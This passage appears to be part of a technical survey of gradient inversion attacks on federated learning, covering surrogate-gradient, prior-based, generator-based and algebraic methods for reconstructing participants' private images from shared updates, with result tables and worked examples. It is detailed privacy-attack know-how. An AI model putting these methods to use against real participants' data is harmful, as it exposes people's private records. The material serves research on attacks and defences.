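Here $\alpha$ is a position on the line between the two sets of weights, and the search adjusts it together with the images. The rest of the objective is the cosine distance and total variation used by Geiping and colleagues. The extra variable adds less than 1% to the computation, and the attacker needs only the two sets of weights and the number of images.

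The method works perfectly in the example with two patients. At the point 42% of the way from the first weights to the last, the errors are about 0.56 and 0.68, and the gradient points in exactly the direction of the total change. The true patients therefore have a cosine distance of zero again.

The example has a suitable point because every gradient in it is a mixture of (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), so training stays in a plane. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko prove that such a point exists for a model with two weights if the loss is convex, the training steps are very small, and no step moves against the overall direction of the change. With three or more weights, there may be no such point. They describe a corkscrew-shaped path for which every gradient along the straight line is 45 degrees away from the total change.

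When a participant trained a small network on 50 images of handwritten characters from the FEMNIST dataset, more than 90% of each gradient's length lay in the same plane. After 50 epochs, the cosine similarity between the total weight change and the gradient was 0.867 at one end of the line between the starting and final weights, and 0.980 at the best point along it.

Zhu, Yao and Blaschko then compared the three approaches on CIFAR-100, using a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, random weights and known labels:

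| Images | Steps | Plain cosine attack | Unrolling | Surrogate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 26.0 dB | 26.7 dB | 28.5 dB |
| 10 | 50 | 16.4 dB | 24.3 dB | 24.2 dB |
| 50 | 50 | 17.9 dB | 20.3 dB | 23.5 dB |
| 50 | 100 | 14.8 dB | 19.5 dB | 21.7 dB |
| 50 | 250 | 12.1 dB | Too much memory | 18.3 dB |

The plain attack treats the weight change as a gradient at the starting weights, and it fails as the number of training steps grows. Unrolling often matched the observed change more closely than the surrogate method but still gave worse images. With 50 images and 50 steps, unrolling had a cosine loss of 0.023, against 0.035 for the surrogate method, but its PSNR was 3.2 dB lower. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko suggest that different data can lead from the same starting weights to the same final weights, in which case a better match does not guarantee a better reconstruction.

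### NL-SME

A single gradient on a straight line only crudely approximates a hundred gradients along a curved path. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) extends the surrogate method so that the evaluation point can move off the line, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance it moves. It also averages the gradients at two points, one on each side of the evaluation point.

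Averaging matters when the gradient is a nonlinear function of the weights. Suppose a model has one weight and its gradient is the weight squared. If training passes through weights 1 and 3, the average gradient is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but the gradient at the average weight is 4. With $\hat\theta$ for the centre and $v = \theta_T - \theta_0$ for the total change, NL-SME compares $v$, with its sign reversed, to

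$$G_h = \tfrac12\left[\,g(\hat\theta + h v) + g(\hat\theta - h v)\,\right]$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the candidate images at the given weights. The search adjusts the images, the centre and the spacing $h$ together. The objective also includes total variation and a term that rewards images the network assigns to the known labels.

NL-SME computes two gradients per iteration and the surrogate method computes one, so Xia and colleagues compared them on an equal budget of 2,000 gradient evaluations. This gave NL-SME 1,000 iterations and the surrogate method 2,000. On the same 50 CIFAR-100 images after 100 training steps, NL-SME scored 26.12 dB and the surrogate method 21.47 dB. The extra iterations did not help the surrogate method, which had reached 21.53 dB after 1,000. The budget did not equalise running time, since at 1,000 iterations each, NL-SME took 25 seconds and the surrogate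 method 17.

| Version of NL-SME | PSNR |
|---|---|
| One point, on the line | 21.54 dB |
| Two points, centre on the line | 24.17 dB |
| One point, off the line | 25.03 dB |
| Two points, centre off the line | 26.12 dB |

All four versions include the label term, and the first scores the same as the original surrogate method, so that term can't explain the improvement. The penalty for leaving the line is essential, because without it PSNR fell to 20.83 dB, lower than for the version that stays on the line. The centre has as many adjustable values as the network has weights, so an unrestricted search can improve the match by moving the centre instead of correcting the images.

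Xia and colleagues also tested FedLeak, an attack that matches only part of the gradient and combines the cosine distance with absolute differences. It scored 14.4 dB on the 100-step update, slightly below the plain cosine attack's 14.9 dB. Both attacks compute the gradient at the starting weights, so changing the distance alone does not correct their inaccurate model of the update.

NL-SME also still worked under heavy compression. When the participant discarded 90% of the gradient entries at every step, PSNR on FEMNIST fell only from 24.2 to 23.0 dB, whereas DLG had failed once more than about 20% were missing. On CIFAR-100, reconstruction quality improved as the participant took more training steps, up to 25, and then declined, perhaps because gradients at several different weights constrain the images more than one gradient does.

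The main experiments used small networks with random weights and gave the attacker the labels. Xia and colleagues also attacked one FEMNIST client at several stages of training. After 20 rounds, all six attacks did worse than at the start, and the unrolling attack overtook NL-SME on PSNR and SSIM. The test on a vision transformer treated each image as a single patch, so it gives little evidence about transformers that split an image into many patches.

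All of these methods assume that participants train with plain gradient descent, where the total change in the weights is the learning rate times the sum of the gradients. Adam breaks that relationship because it rescales each weight's step using a running record of past gradients. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko leave Adam to future work. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026), on fine-tuning language models, points out that under Adam an attacker can't recover the gradients of individual steps from the final change, and that different training paths can produce the same change. Its attack plants a backdoor in the model so that each neuron responds to only one example, which an honest-but-curious server could not do.

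## Adding knowledge about images

The attacks described so far use little information beyond the gradient. Most assume the label is known, keep pixel values in the valid range and use total variation to favour smooth images. Stronger outside knowledge can help an attacker choose between images with the same gradient and fill in details that barely affect the gradient.

### The penalty as a prior

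Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, treat gradient inversion as a problem in probability. An attacker who has seen the gradient $g^*$ wants the image $x$ that most probably produced it. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

$$p(x \mid g^*) \propto p(g^* \mid x)\; p(x)$$

The likelihood, $p(g^* \mid x)$, is the probability of observing this gradient if the image was $x$. The prior, $p(x)$, is how probable image $x$ was before we observed the gradient. In the hospital example, two different pairs of patients fit the total gradient of (4, 3, 2) exactly, so their likelihoods are equal. If no other pair fits, and one of the two is four times as common as the other among real patients, the more common pair has a probability of 80%.

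The matching loss comes from the likelihood. If the observed gradient is the true one plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable image is the one that minimises

$$\|g(x) - g^*\|^2 - 2\sigma^2 \log p(x)$$

The first term is DLG's squared distance, and the second penalizes improbable images. Balunović and colleagues show that earlier attacks, including GradInversion by Yin and colleagues, fit this pattern, each making its own assumptions.

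| Attack | Assumed noise in the gradient | Images the prior favours |
|---|---|---|
| DLG | Gaussian | None |
| Cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues | A distribution over angles | Smooth images |
| GradInversion | Gaussian | Smooth images with small pixel values and typical activations |

The formula also implies that the penalty should weaken as the noise shrinks, so for an exact gradient the prior should only choose among images that match it perfectly. Attackers usually give the penalty a fixed weight anyway because it helps the search, but this shifts the answer. Suppose a gradient reveals two neighbouring pixel values, 3 and 1, exactly. If the attacker minimizes the squared error plus 0.1 times the squared difference between the two pixels, the result is 2.83 and 1.17.

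In *Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the inversion influence function, prove more generally that with a total-variation penalty, a wrong image can have a lower total loss than the true one. Their searches often ended at such images, especially with large batches.

An attack also works better when it assumes the right kind of noise. Balunović and colleagues attacked single CIFAR-10 images on an untrained network, where they set a random half of the gradient's entries to zero and added Gaussian noise. A Bayesian attack that modelled both steps scored 20.73 dB, against 18.73 dB for the cosine distance and 16.60 dB for the squared distance, although all three used the same total-variation prior. The squared distance penalises the true image for every entry that the participant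 set to zero. With Gaussian noise alone, the squared distance corresponds to the correct likelihood, and it scored about the same as the Bayesian attack.

### GradInversion term by term

GradInversion reconstructs batches of 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs. It starts from random noise and minimises

$$\alpha_G \sum_l \|g_l(x) - g^*_l\| + \alpha_{\text{tv}}\,\text{TV}(x) + \alpha_2 \|x\| + \alpha_{\text{BN}}\, R_{\text{BN}}(x) + \alpha_{\text{group}} \|x - \bar{x}\|$$

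where $l$ runs over the layers and each $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. The first term adds up the Euclidean distance between gradients in each layer. Because the distances are not squared, a layer whose entries are ten times smaller has a tenth of the influence instead of a hundredth. Yin and colleagues found that this distance worked better than the cosine, so GradInversion's gains do not come from the change that helped Geiping and colleagues.

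The attack needs labels before it can compute any of this, and it infers them from the last layer's gradient. For a single image, the true class's row is the one with negative entries, but in a batch the other images' contributions can cancel them. Suppose one image has activations of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the network gives its true class a probability of 0.2. A second image, from a different class, has activations of 0, 8 and 1, and the network gives the first image's class a probability of 0.3. The two contributions to that class's row add up to (−1.6, 2.4, −0.1). These entries have a positive sum, so a rule that looks for a negative sum misses the class. GradInversion instead takes the smallest entry in each row, here −1.6, and picks the classes with the lowest values, as many as there are images. On ImageNet validation images it recovered 99.5% of labels in batches of 8 and 98.1% in batches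 of 96, compared with 96.1% and 82.1% for the sum rule. Neither rule works if two images in the batch share a label.

The penalty $R_{\text{BN}}$ uses the batch normalisation layers. For each layer, it compares the mean and variance of the candidates' activations with target values $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$:

$$R_{\text{BN}}(x) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(x) - \mu_l\| + \sum_l \|\sigma^2_l(x) - \sigma^2_l\|$$

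The targets can be the averages over the whole training set, which the model stores. These act as an ordinary prior, because they favour images that activate the network as typical photographs do. But Yin and colleagues mostly used the exact statistics of the private batch, which some distributed training systems share so that all machines normalise in the same way. Those statistics are additional measurements of the private data. ResNet-50 has 53,120 of them, about one for every three pixel values in a single image.

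The last term pushes several runs toward the same image. Runs that start from different noise tend to put the same object in slightly different places, because shifted images can have similar gradients. GradInversion runs eight searches together. After 5,000 of the 20,000 iterations, it averages the eight candidates, aligns each candidate with the average, and averages the aligned versions to get $\bar{x}$. The term then penalizes each candidate's distance from $\bar{x}$, and the attack repeats the alignment every 100 iterations.

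Yin and colleagues added the terms one at a time, on a batch of eight images and a ResNet-50:

| Terms in the objective | Gradient-matching loss | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting noise) | 8.63 | 9.96 dB | 1.351 |
| Gradient matching | 4.19 | 10.75 dB | 0.919 |
| + image penalties, including batch statistics | 3.21 | 12.06 dB | 0.655 |
| + agreement with a plain average | 2.92 | 12.26 dB | 0.578 |
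| + agreement after alignment | 2.69 | 12.93 dB | 0.484 |

Each added term lowered the final matching loss, even though the terms compete with it. The extra knowledge therefore helped the search find better matches, as well as choose between equally good ones. The true images would have a matching loss of zero, but the final loss is still far from that, so the remaining error is at least partly due to the search failing to find the best match.

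A PSNR of 12.93 dB is only slightly higher than a flat grey square can score, even though Yin and colleagues aligned the images before measuring it. The gain is clearer on LPIPS, where lower is better, and the published reconstructions are recognisable. On the same batch, the attack of Geiping and colleagues had a PSNR of 11.70 dB and an LPIPS of 0.749. When GradInversion used stored averages instead of the exact statistics, it scored 11.24 dB and 0.633, which is slightly worse than Geiping's attack on PSNR but better on LPIPS.

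The choice of network also helped. Its weights came from self-supervised training (training without labels), followed by supervised training of the last layer only. LPIPS was 0.584 on a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way and 0.693 on a ResNet-18.

Reconstruction quality fell as batches grew to 48 images, the most that fitted on one 32 GB graphics card. To measure how well the reconstructions still identified the originals, Yin and colleagues searched the dataset for the image most similar to each reconstruction and counted how often it was the original. At a batch size of 48, it was the original for about 28% of images. Someone who knew only the correct label and guessed among the 50 validation images of that class would be right 2% of the time. The share of correct matches nearly doubled for images with unusually large gradients.

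### Taking away the batch statistics and labels

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, asked how much of this success depended on information a server would not normally have. GradInversion's code was not available, so they tested the attack of Geiping and colleagues. They noticed that that attack's published code also gave the attacker the labels and exact normalisation statistics of the private batch.

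In their more realistic setting, participants keep their batch statistics to themselves and release only averages at the end of training. The attacker can normalise the candidate images with these averages, but this gave poor reconstructions. Alternatively, the attacker can use the candidates' own statistics and add $R_{\text{BN}}$ to keep them close to the averages. With 16 CIFAR-10 images, this worked much better but lost some detail. For a single ImageNet photograph, even the best of five attempts was unrecognisable.

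The measured loss of quality on small images was modest. With known labels but no batch statistics, mean LPIPS rose from 0.41 to 0.49 for batches of 16 and from 0.45 to 0.48 for batches of 32. Another table in the paper gives the starting value for batches of 16 as 0.45, so the rise for that batch size may be only half as large. The evidence for a collapse on large images is mostly example pictures.

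Labels are harder to recover on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so images in a batch often share one. The rules for reading labels off the gradient can find which classes are present but not how many images each has. Huang and colleagues tested the worst case for the attacker, who has to search for labels and images together, and the reconstructions of a batch of 16 got visibly worse.

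*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) estimates each mini-batch's statistics instead of assuming that the attacker has them. This is possible when participants return updated normalisation averages along with their weights. The stored average typically moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's value, so if a stored mean goes from 5 to 5.2 in one step, the batch's mean was 7. Valadi and colleagues caution that recovering medical images this way relies heavily on knowing what such scans look like, and that this knowledge doesn't carry over to ordinary photographs.

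Other researchers looked for knowledge that is easier to get. Du and colleagues rank attackers' assumptions by how realistic they are. Total variation comes first because it is freely available. Knowledge of the data distribution comes next, since a server that knows the task can often find similar public images. Details of a participant's training settings are harder to get, and batch statistics are harder still. Only tampering with the model ranks as less realistic than knowing the batch statistics.

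### Searching with an image generator

A generator is a network that turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. If an attacker has a generator $G$ trained on similar images, the search can look for a code instead of an image:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z\; D\big(g(G(z)),\, g^*\big), \qquad \hat{x} = G(\hat{z})$$

where $D$ is any distance between gradients. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 pixel values, while a code for StyleGAN, a well-known generator, has at most 8,192 numbers. In Bayesian terms, the prior gives zero probability to any image that the generator cannot produce.

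This is also the weakness of the approach, because the generator usually can't produce the private image exactly. Jeon and colleagues found that a search over codes quickly reached a plausible image and then stopped improving. Their attack, GIAS, therefore has a second stage, which keeps the code and adjusts the generator's own weights to fit the gradient. They tested it on batches of four ImageNet images, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with an untrained ResNet-18:

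| Search over | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 13.78 dB | 0.438 |
| Codes | 14.27 dB | 0.323 |
| Codes, then generator weights (GIAS) | 15.58 dB | 0.302 |
| Pixels, with exact batch statistics | 15.52 dB | 0.365 |
| GIAS, with exact batch statistics | 16.31 dB | 0.286 |

The generator therefore helped the attack about as much as the batch statistics that Huang and colleagues objected to. Jeon and colleagues also showed that an attacker without a suitable generator can train one from the gradients that participants send over many rounds.

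They prove that the image generated from the best latent code approaches the true image as the generator improves. But the proof assumes that only the true image minimises the matching loss, so it does not cover cases where the attacker needs the prior to choose between images that match the gradient equally well.

GGL, the attack in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022), searches only over codes. It attacks gradients that a participant has deliberately degraded.

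*GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) finds the best code, then discards the generator's first layers and adjusts the activations that feed the remaining ones, moving layer by layer towards the output. Later layers can produce a wider range of images, including unrealistic ones, so the attack keeps each stage within a fixed distance of where the previous one ended. It returns the image with the lowest matching loss from any stage. On single 64 × 64 ImageNet images and an untrained ResNet-18, without batch statistics, GIFD scored 20.05 dB, GIAS 17.49 dB and the cosine attack 17.08 dB.

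A generator helps more when its training images resemble the private ones. On faces, which are similar in structure, GIAS beat the cosine attack by almost 5 dB. On 15 paintings of guitars, elephants and horses, with a generator trained on ImageNet, GIAS scored 17.28 dB, below the cosine attack's 18.35 dB. GIFD still beat both, with 19.33 dB.

### Untrained networks

An attacker can also use an untrained generator. When a convolutional network with random initial weights learns to reproduce a noisy photograph, it reproduces the clean photograph first and the noise only later. Its structure therefore acts as a prior that favours natural images over noise. Zhang and colleagues used this prior in their attack, CI-Net, which feeds the network a fixed random input and adjusts only its weights until the gradient of its output matches the observed gradient.

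They recommend giving the generator more weights than the attacked model so that it can produce the true images. When the attacked model had 330,000 weights, generators with 8 or 16 channels per layer did poorly, while one with 128 recovered the images almost perfectly. A generator with about 60 times as many weights as the model also worked, but more slowly.

CI-Net's advantage was greatest with large batches. For 128 CIFAR-10 images, it scored 31.40 dB with an SSIM of 0.98, while GIAS scored 11.05 dB and the cosine attack 8.03 dB. For 24 ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels, CI-Net scored 19.64 dB, and no other attack exceeded 8.03 dB.

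These results suggest that a gradient averaged over 128 images can hold enough information to recover all of them, and that the other attacks failed to find it. The generator had not been trained on photographs, so the details specific to each image must have come from the gradient. But the result may not carry over to ordinary trained networks, because the attacked ResNet-18 used sigmoids instead of ReLUs, as in DLG, and Zhang and colleagues generated its weights from random seeds.

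Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *GI-NAS* that the best generator architecture varied from batch to batch. GI-NAS generates 5,000 architectures at random, gives each the same random input, and computes the matching loss of its first output. It then optimises only the architecture with the lowest loss. This initial loss is a useful but imperfect predictor of the final PSNR, with a rank correlation of −0.63 on CIFAR-10 and −0.71 on ImageNet.

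GI-NAS spent about 12% of its running time choosing the architecture. For four 256 × 256 ImageNet images, it reached a PSNR of 23.26 dB, compared with 21.99 dB for CI-Net. For 32 images the gap was wider, 20.00 dB against 16.13 dB. In a separate test, PSNR rose from 21.50 dB with one candidate architecture to 24.16 dB with 5,000, then fell to 22.96 dB with 9,000. Choosing by initial loss can evidently favor networks that happen to start near the right gradient but are bad at producing the images.

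### Diffusion models and learned inversion

Diffusion models offer a richer prior than earlier generators. They learn to remove noise from images in many small steps, and can therefore turn pure noise into a realistic picture. Each step relies on an estimate of the slope of $\log p(x)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Bayes' rule gives the change needed to take the gradient into account:

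$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid g^*) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(g^* \mid x)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second is the negative slope of the matching loss, scaled by the noise level, which moves each denoising step towards a better match. This is an approximation, because the image is still noisy at most steps and the attacked network is meant for clean images. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the approach to gradients with added Gaussian noise, where ordinary matching would reproduce the noise in the image.

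An attacker who has the model can also avoid the search by computing the gradients of any number of public images, then training a second network to turn a gradient back into its image. *Learning to Invert* (2022) uses this method against defences that compress gradients or add noise to them, and recovers data where search-based attacks had failed. The network learns the defence's effect from examples, so the attacker doesn't have to write down a likelihood.

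A network trained to reconstruct images from gradients by minimising squared error outputs the average of all the images that could have produced a gradient, weighted by their probability. If two neighbouring pixels are equally likely to be (3, 1) or (1, 3), it outputs (2, 2), so ambiguous details become blurry. A fully connected layer with 1,000 units would need 25.6 billion weights to take ResNet-50's gradient as input, so the attacker has to compress the gradient first. The attacker also has to keep retraining the network, because every round of federated learning changes the relationship between images and gradients.

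Researchers who design defences still take the earlier generators seriously. Three of the five attacks in the tests in *CENSOR* (2025) use them.

### Recovering an image or inventing one

A strong prior can produce a convincing image that does not match the training image. A generator trained on faces will return a face whatever the gradient contains. Defence tests by Fang and colleagues suggest that this happens with GGL. The scores below are PSNRs for single ImageNet images. Soteria is a defence that distorts the gradient of one layer.

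| Attack | No defence | Gaussian noise | Clipping | 90% of entries removed | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine attack | 17.08 dB | 11.07 dB | 16.44 dB | 12.08 dB | 9.19 dB |
| GGL | 13.39 dB | 12.76 dB | 12.79 dB | 12.68 dB | 12.84 dB |
| GIFD | 20.05 dB | 13.26 dB | 18.90 dB | 16.02 dB | 18.32 dB |

GGL's score hardly changes when the gradient loses most of its information, which suggests that the generator and the label contribute most of the result. GIFD's score varies with the quality of the gradient, as it should if the attack is using the gradient. On faces with Gaussian noise, GGL scored higher than GIFD (14.90 dB against 13.71 dB), but Fang and colleagues note that GGL's faces were well formed but quite different from the originals. Yu and colleagues observed the same thing on ImageNet, where GGL had better SSIM and LPIPS than their own attack under noise.

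A reconstruction with a low matching loss can still contain content that was not in the original image. Zhang and colleagues used an earlier generator architecture to reconstruct 128 CIFAR-10 images and reached a mean matching loss of about 0.00005, but many of the images were blurred and looked little like the originals. Fang and colleagues found that searching too many of the generator's layers lowered the matching loss but moved the images further from the originals. To choose the layer at which to stop, they had to use separate images whose originals they could see.

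This objection applies to some attacks more than others. Yin and colleagues compared GradInversion with DeepInversion, which uses the network and the correct labels but no gradient. DeepInversion's images were realistic but had little visible connection to the private ones, and they scored an LPIPS of 0.728 against GradInversion's 0.484 (lower is better). Some of that gap comes from GradInversion's use of exact batch statistics, but it still reached 0.633 with stored averages, so the gradient added information. CI-Net's near-perfect CIFAR-10 images are even harder to explain as invention, although its network's structure still limits what it can recover. When Zhang and colleagues replaced four photographs with random noise, CI-Net failed to reconstruct the noise.

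A real attacker has no original image to compare the reconstruction with, but can check it by running the attack several times from different starting points. Details that the gradient determines should recur, while invented ones should vary. However, a strong prior can produce the same false detail every time. GradInversion's agreement term makes the check useless because it forces the runs to converge on a common image.

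## Recovering inputs by algebra

Priors guide a search through possible images, but for some layers an attacker can recover the inputs directly, because the gradient is a product that linear algebra can factor. This avoids the non-convex search over pixels that often fails on larger networks. These attacks need particular kinds of layers with enough neurons, and for batches they usually also need neurons that respond to only some of the examples.

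### Dividing by the bias gradient

Neuron $j$ of a fully connected layer computes $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, where $x$ is the layer's input, $w_j$ the neuron's weights and $b_j$ its bias. Raising the bias slightly raises $z_j$ by the same amount, and raising a weight raises $z_j$ by that amount times the matching input value. For a single example, the chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}\, x$$

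Each row of the weight gradient is one neuron's bias gradient times the input. If a neuron's bias gradient is 0.5 and its row is (1, −0.5), dividing the row by 0.5 gives the input, (2, −1). The attacker doesn't need the label, the weights or any knowledge of the later layers. Every neuron with a nonzero bias gradient gives a copy of the input, and Zhu and Blaschko point out that an attacker can average the copies if the gradient is noisy.

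With a second example, the division no longer recovers the input. If the second input is (0, 3) and the derivative of the loss with respect to the same neuron's output is 0.25, the example adds (0, 0.75) to the row and 0.25 to the bias gradient, so the server receives (1, 0.25) and 0.75. The ratio is (1.33, 0.33), which is two thirds of the first input plus one third of the second. If the second derivative were −0.25, the ratio would be (4, −5), which resembles neither input.

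### R-GAP

Zhu and Blaschko's R-GAP attack extends the algebra to convolutional layers and to layers without biases. It takes the gradient of a single image on a two-class network and works backwards from the last layer.

1. The attacker multiplies each weight in the last layer by its gradient entry and adds up the products. The sum depends only on $\mu$, the score for the correct answer, so the attacker can solve for $\mu$. Sometimes two values fit, which is where the twin images come from.
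2. The score gives the error at the output. Dividing the last layer's gradient by that error gives the activations that entered the layer.
3. The attacker inverts the activation function to get the previous layer's outputs, and passes the error back through the known weights, as ordinary training does.
4. The outputs and errors give two sets of linear equations for the previous layer's input, which the attacker solves by least squares.
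5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the attacker reaches the input of the first layer, which is the image.

A small convolution shows why step 4 needs both sets of equations. A filter with weights 1 and 2 slides over three unknown values, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and produces two outputs, both 5. The outputs give only two equations for the three unknowns, $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ and $x_2 + 2x_3 = 5$. If the errors at the two positions are 1 and 0.5, and the filter's gradient is (3.5, 2), the attacker also has $x_1 + 0.5x_2 = 3.5$ and $x_2 + 0.5x_3 = 2$. The four equations have one solution, (3, 1, 2).

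Errors accumulate because each layer's equations use the previous solution. A small mistake in the last convolutional layer's input changes the outputs and backpropagated errors used to solve the layer before it. The condition number of a system of equations is the largest factor by which solving it can magnify a relative error. On the LeNet with leaky ReLU units, the condition numbers of the three convolutional layers, from first to last, were about 1,200, 1,300 and 14. With sigmoids they were about 18,000, 6,100 and 32. R-GAP's mean squared error was $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ with sigmoids, about 700,000 times its error with leaky ReLU.

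DLG showed the opposite pattern, failing on the leaky ReLU network but reaching an error of only $3.7 \times 10^{-8}$ on the sigmoid one. Zhu and Blaschko also tried starting DLG from R-GAP's answer. On the sigmoid network, this cut R-GAP's error about a hundredfold and took 8% of DLG's usual iterations, but on the leaky ReLU network it made a nearly perfect reconstruction worse.

R-GAP also fails abruptly when one layer has too few equations to determine its input. On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, its error was 0.010, compared with 0.050 for DLG. When Zhu and Blaschko cut the second convolutional layer to 20 channels, R-GAP's error rose to 1.4, while DLG's was 0.053. R-GAP solves each layer separately, whereas DLG fits all layers at once, so constraints from one layer can make up for a shortage in another. Given a batch of images, R-GAP returns a mixture of them.

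### R-CONV

ReLU is a problem for R-GAP because the attacker loses an equation for each inactive unit. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) describes R-CONV, a method that needs only the errors, not the layer's outputs before the activation function. To pass an error back through ReLU, the attacker only has to know whether the unit was active, and a positive activation means that it was.

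R-CONV recovers the input of the first fully connected layer by dividing that layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. It then multiplies the bias gradient by the layer's weights to get the error and passes the error back through the activation function. With this error, it solves for the input of the last convolutional layer from that layer's weight gradient alone. It repeats this for each earlier layer. The attacker can solve for each input channel separately, which keeps the systems of equations small.

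The drawback is that this method needs many filters. Each filter of $K \times K$ weights gives $K^2$ equations per input channel, and each channel has as many unknowns as it has positions. Recovering a 224 × 224 image with 7 × 7 filters would require 1,024 of them, but ResNet-50 has only 64 in its first layer. For larger images, Eltaras and colleagues therefore use the weight gradients only in the later convolutional layers and go back to inverting the outputs in the early ones, which rules out ReLU. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect at 64 × 64 pixels and visibly degraded at 112 × 112.

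On small images, R-CONV was fast and accurate. On variants of LeNet, it reached a mean squared error of $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ in about 6 seconds, compared with 0.093 in 61 seconds for DLG. On variants of the network from the R-GAP experiments, it took 2.5 seconds, compared with 232 for R-GAP. These results are averages over only the images that Eltaras and colleagues show in their figures, and all the networks were small. Eltaras and colleagues expect max pooling to make recovery harder. R-CONV also works less well with SiLU and GELU, smooth relatives of ReLU, because their slope is not a simple function of their output.

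For batches, Eltaras and colleagues use the last layer, which has one row per class. They assume that a single example dominates each row, divide each row's weight gradient by its bias gradient, and trace each result back through the network separately. On CIFAR-100, this recovered all 8 images from a batch of 8, 15 from a batch of 16, 24 from 32, and 32 from 48. Two images with the same label contribute heavily to the same row, which breaks the assumption. In a random batch of 48 images from 100 classes, about 30 have a label that no other image shares, so repeated labels could explain most of the missed images.

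### A batch gradient as a product of two matrices

Dividing rows works only if one example dominates. The other batch attacks start from the structure of the whole weight gradient. For a fully connected layer,

$$G = D X$$

where row $i$ of $X$ is the input of example $i$, and $D$ has one row per neuron and one column per example. Entry $(j, i)$ of $D$ is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to neuron $j$'s output on example $i$. However wide the layer is, the rank of $G$ is at most the batch size $B$. Without noise, an attacker who doesn't know the batch size can usually read it off the rank. The same low rank helps attackers recover text from language models.

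The attacker sees $G$ but not its two factors, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Suppose the two inputs are again (2, −1) and (0, 3), and a second neuron has derivatives of 0.1 and 0.4 for them. The rows of $G$ are then (1, 0.25) and (0.2, 1.1), and the bias gradients are 0.75 and 0.5. The inputs (1, 1) and (0, 3) produce the same gradients if the derivatives are 1 and −0.25 at the first neuron and 0.2 and 0.3 at the second. To choose between such pairs, the attacker needs more information about the inputs or the derivatives.

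Any factorisation $G = LR$ with the right rank is related to the true one by a single $B \times B$ matrix $Q$, with $D = LQ$ and $X = Q^{-1}R$, so an attacker only has to find $Q$. For 64 Tiny-ImageNet images, each 64 × 64 pixels in colour, $Q$ has 4,096 entries, while a search over pixels has 786,432 unknowns.

### Separating the images by their statistics

*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) treats each neuron's gradient row as a different mixture of the same images, much as each microphone at a party records a different mixture of the same voices. It separates the images with independent component analysis, a standard signal-processing method. The attack looks for a $B \times B$ unmixing matrix that turns the gradient rows back into images. It favours matrices that produce images whose pixel values are far from normally distributed, since those of real images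 rarely follow a normal distribution. It also penalises similar rows in the matrix, which would return the same image twice, and uses total variation to favour smooth images.

When Kariyappa and colleagues removed one term at a time from the objective, LPIPS (lower is better) rose from 0.081 to 0.092 without the non-normality term, to 0.368 without total variation and to 0.546 without the penalty on similar rows. The attack therefore still depends on a simple prior about images. It can also return the negative of an image, which the attacker can recognize by eye and invert.

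Their first tests used a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, trained for 20 epochs. The table gives LPIPS for the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues and for the Cocktail Party Attack:

| Batch size | CIFAR-10, cosine | CIFAR-10, Cocktail Party | Tiny-ImageNet, cosine | Tiny-ImageNet, Cocktail Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.283 | 0.101 | 0.182 | 0.082 |
| 64 | 0.569 | 0.352 | 0.620 | 0.217 |
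| 256 | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.720 | 0.388 |

The layer must have at least as many neurons as the batch has examples, so the largest possible batch for this network was 256. The advantage also disappeared under light noise. With a batch of eight images and noise of standard deviation 0.0001 added to a gradient scaled to length 1, the Cocktail Party Attack scored 0.474 and the cosine attack 0.426.

Kariyappa and colleagues then attacked VGG-16, a trained ImageNet classifier with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The algebra applies only to the fully connected layers, so it recovers the activations that enter them. A second stage searches over pixels for an image that produces those activations. With 256 images, LPIPS was 0.495, compared with 0.652 for the cosine attack. With 1,024 images, it was 0.509. The recovered activations were nearly perfect in most cases, so most of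 the remaining error seems to come from the second stage. Kariyappa and colleagues expect that stage to be harder when the network passes fewer activations to its fully connected layer. ResNet-50 passes only 2,048 per image, because it averages over all positions first.

### Using the zeros that ReLU leaves

*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) separates a batch exactly, without assuming anything about images. If a ReLU unit is off for an example, the corresponding entry of $D$ is zero. With random weights, about half the entries are zero, and a wrong choice of $Q$ mixes the columns of $D$ and removes most of those zeros.

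For example, five neurons could receive the inputs (2, −1) and (0, 3). The attacker sees the gradient rows but not the derivatives.

| Neuron | Derivative, first example | Derivative, second example | Gradient row | First entry + 2 × second | 4 × second entry − first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (1, −0.5) | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | (0, 1.2) | 2.4 | 4.8 |
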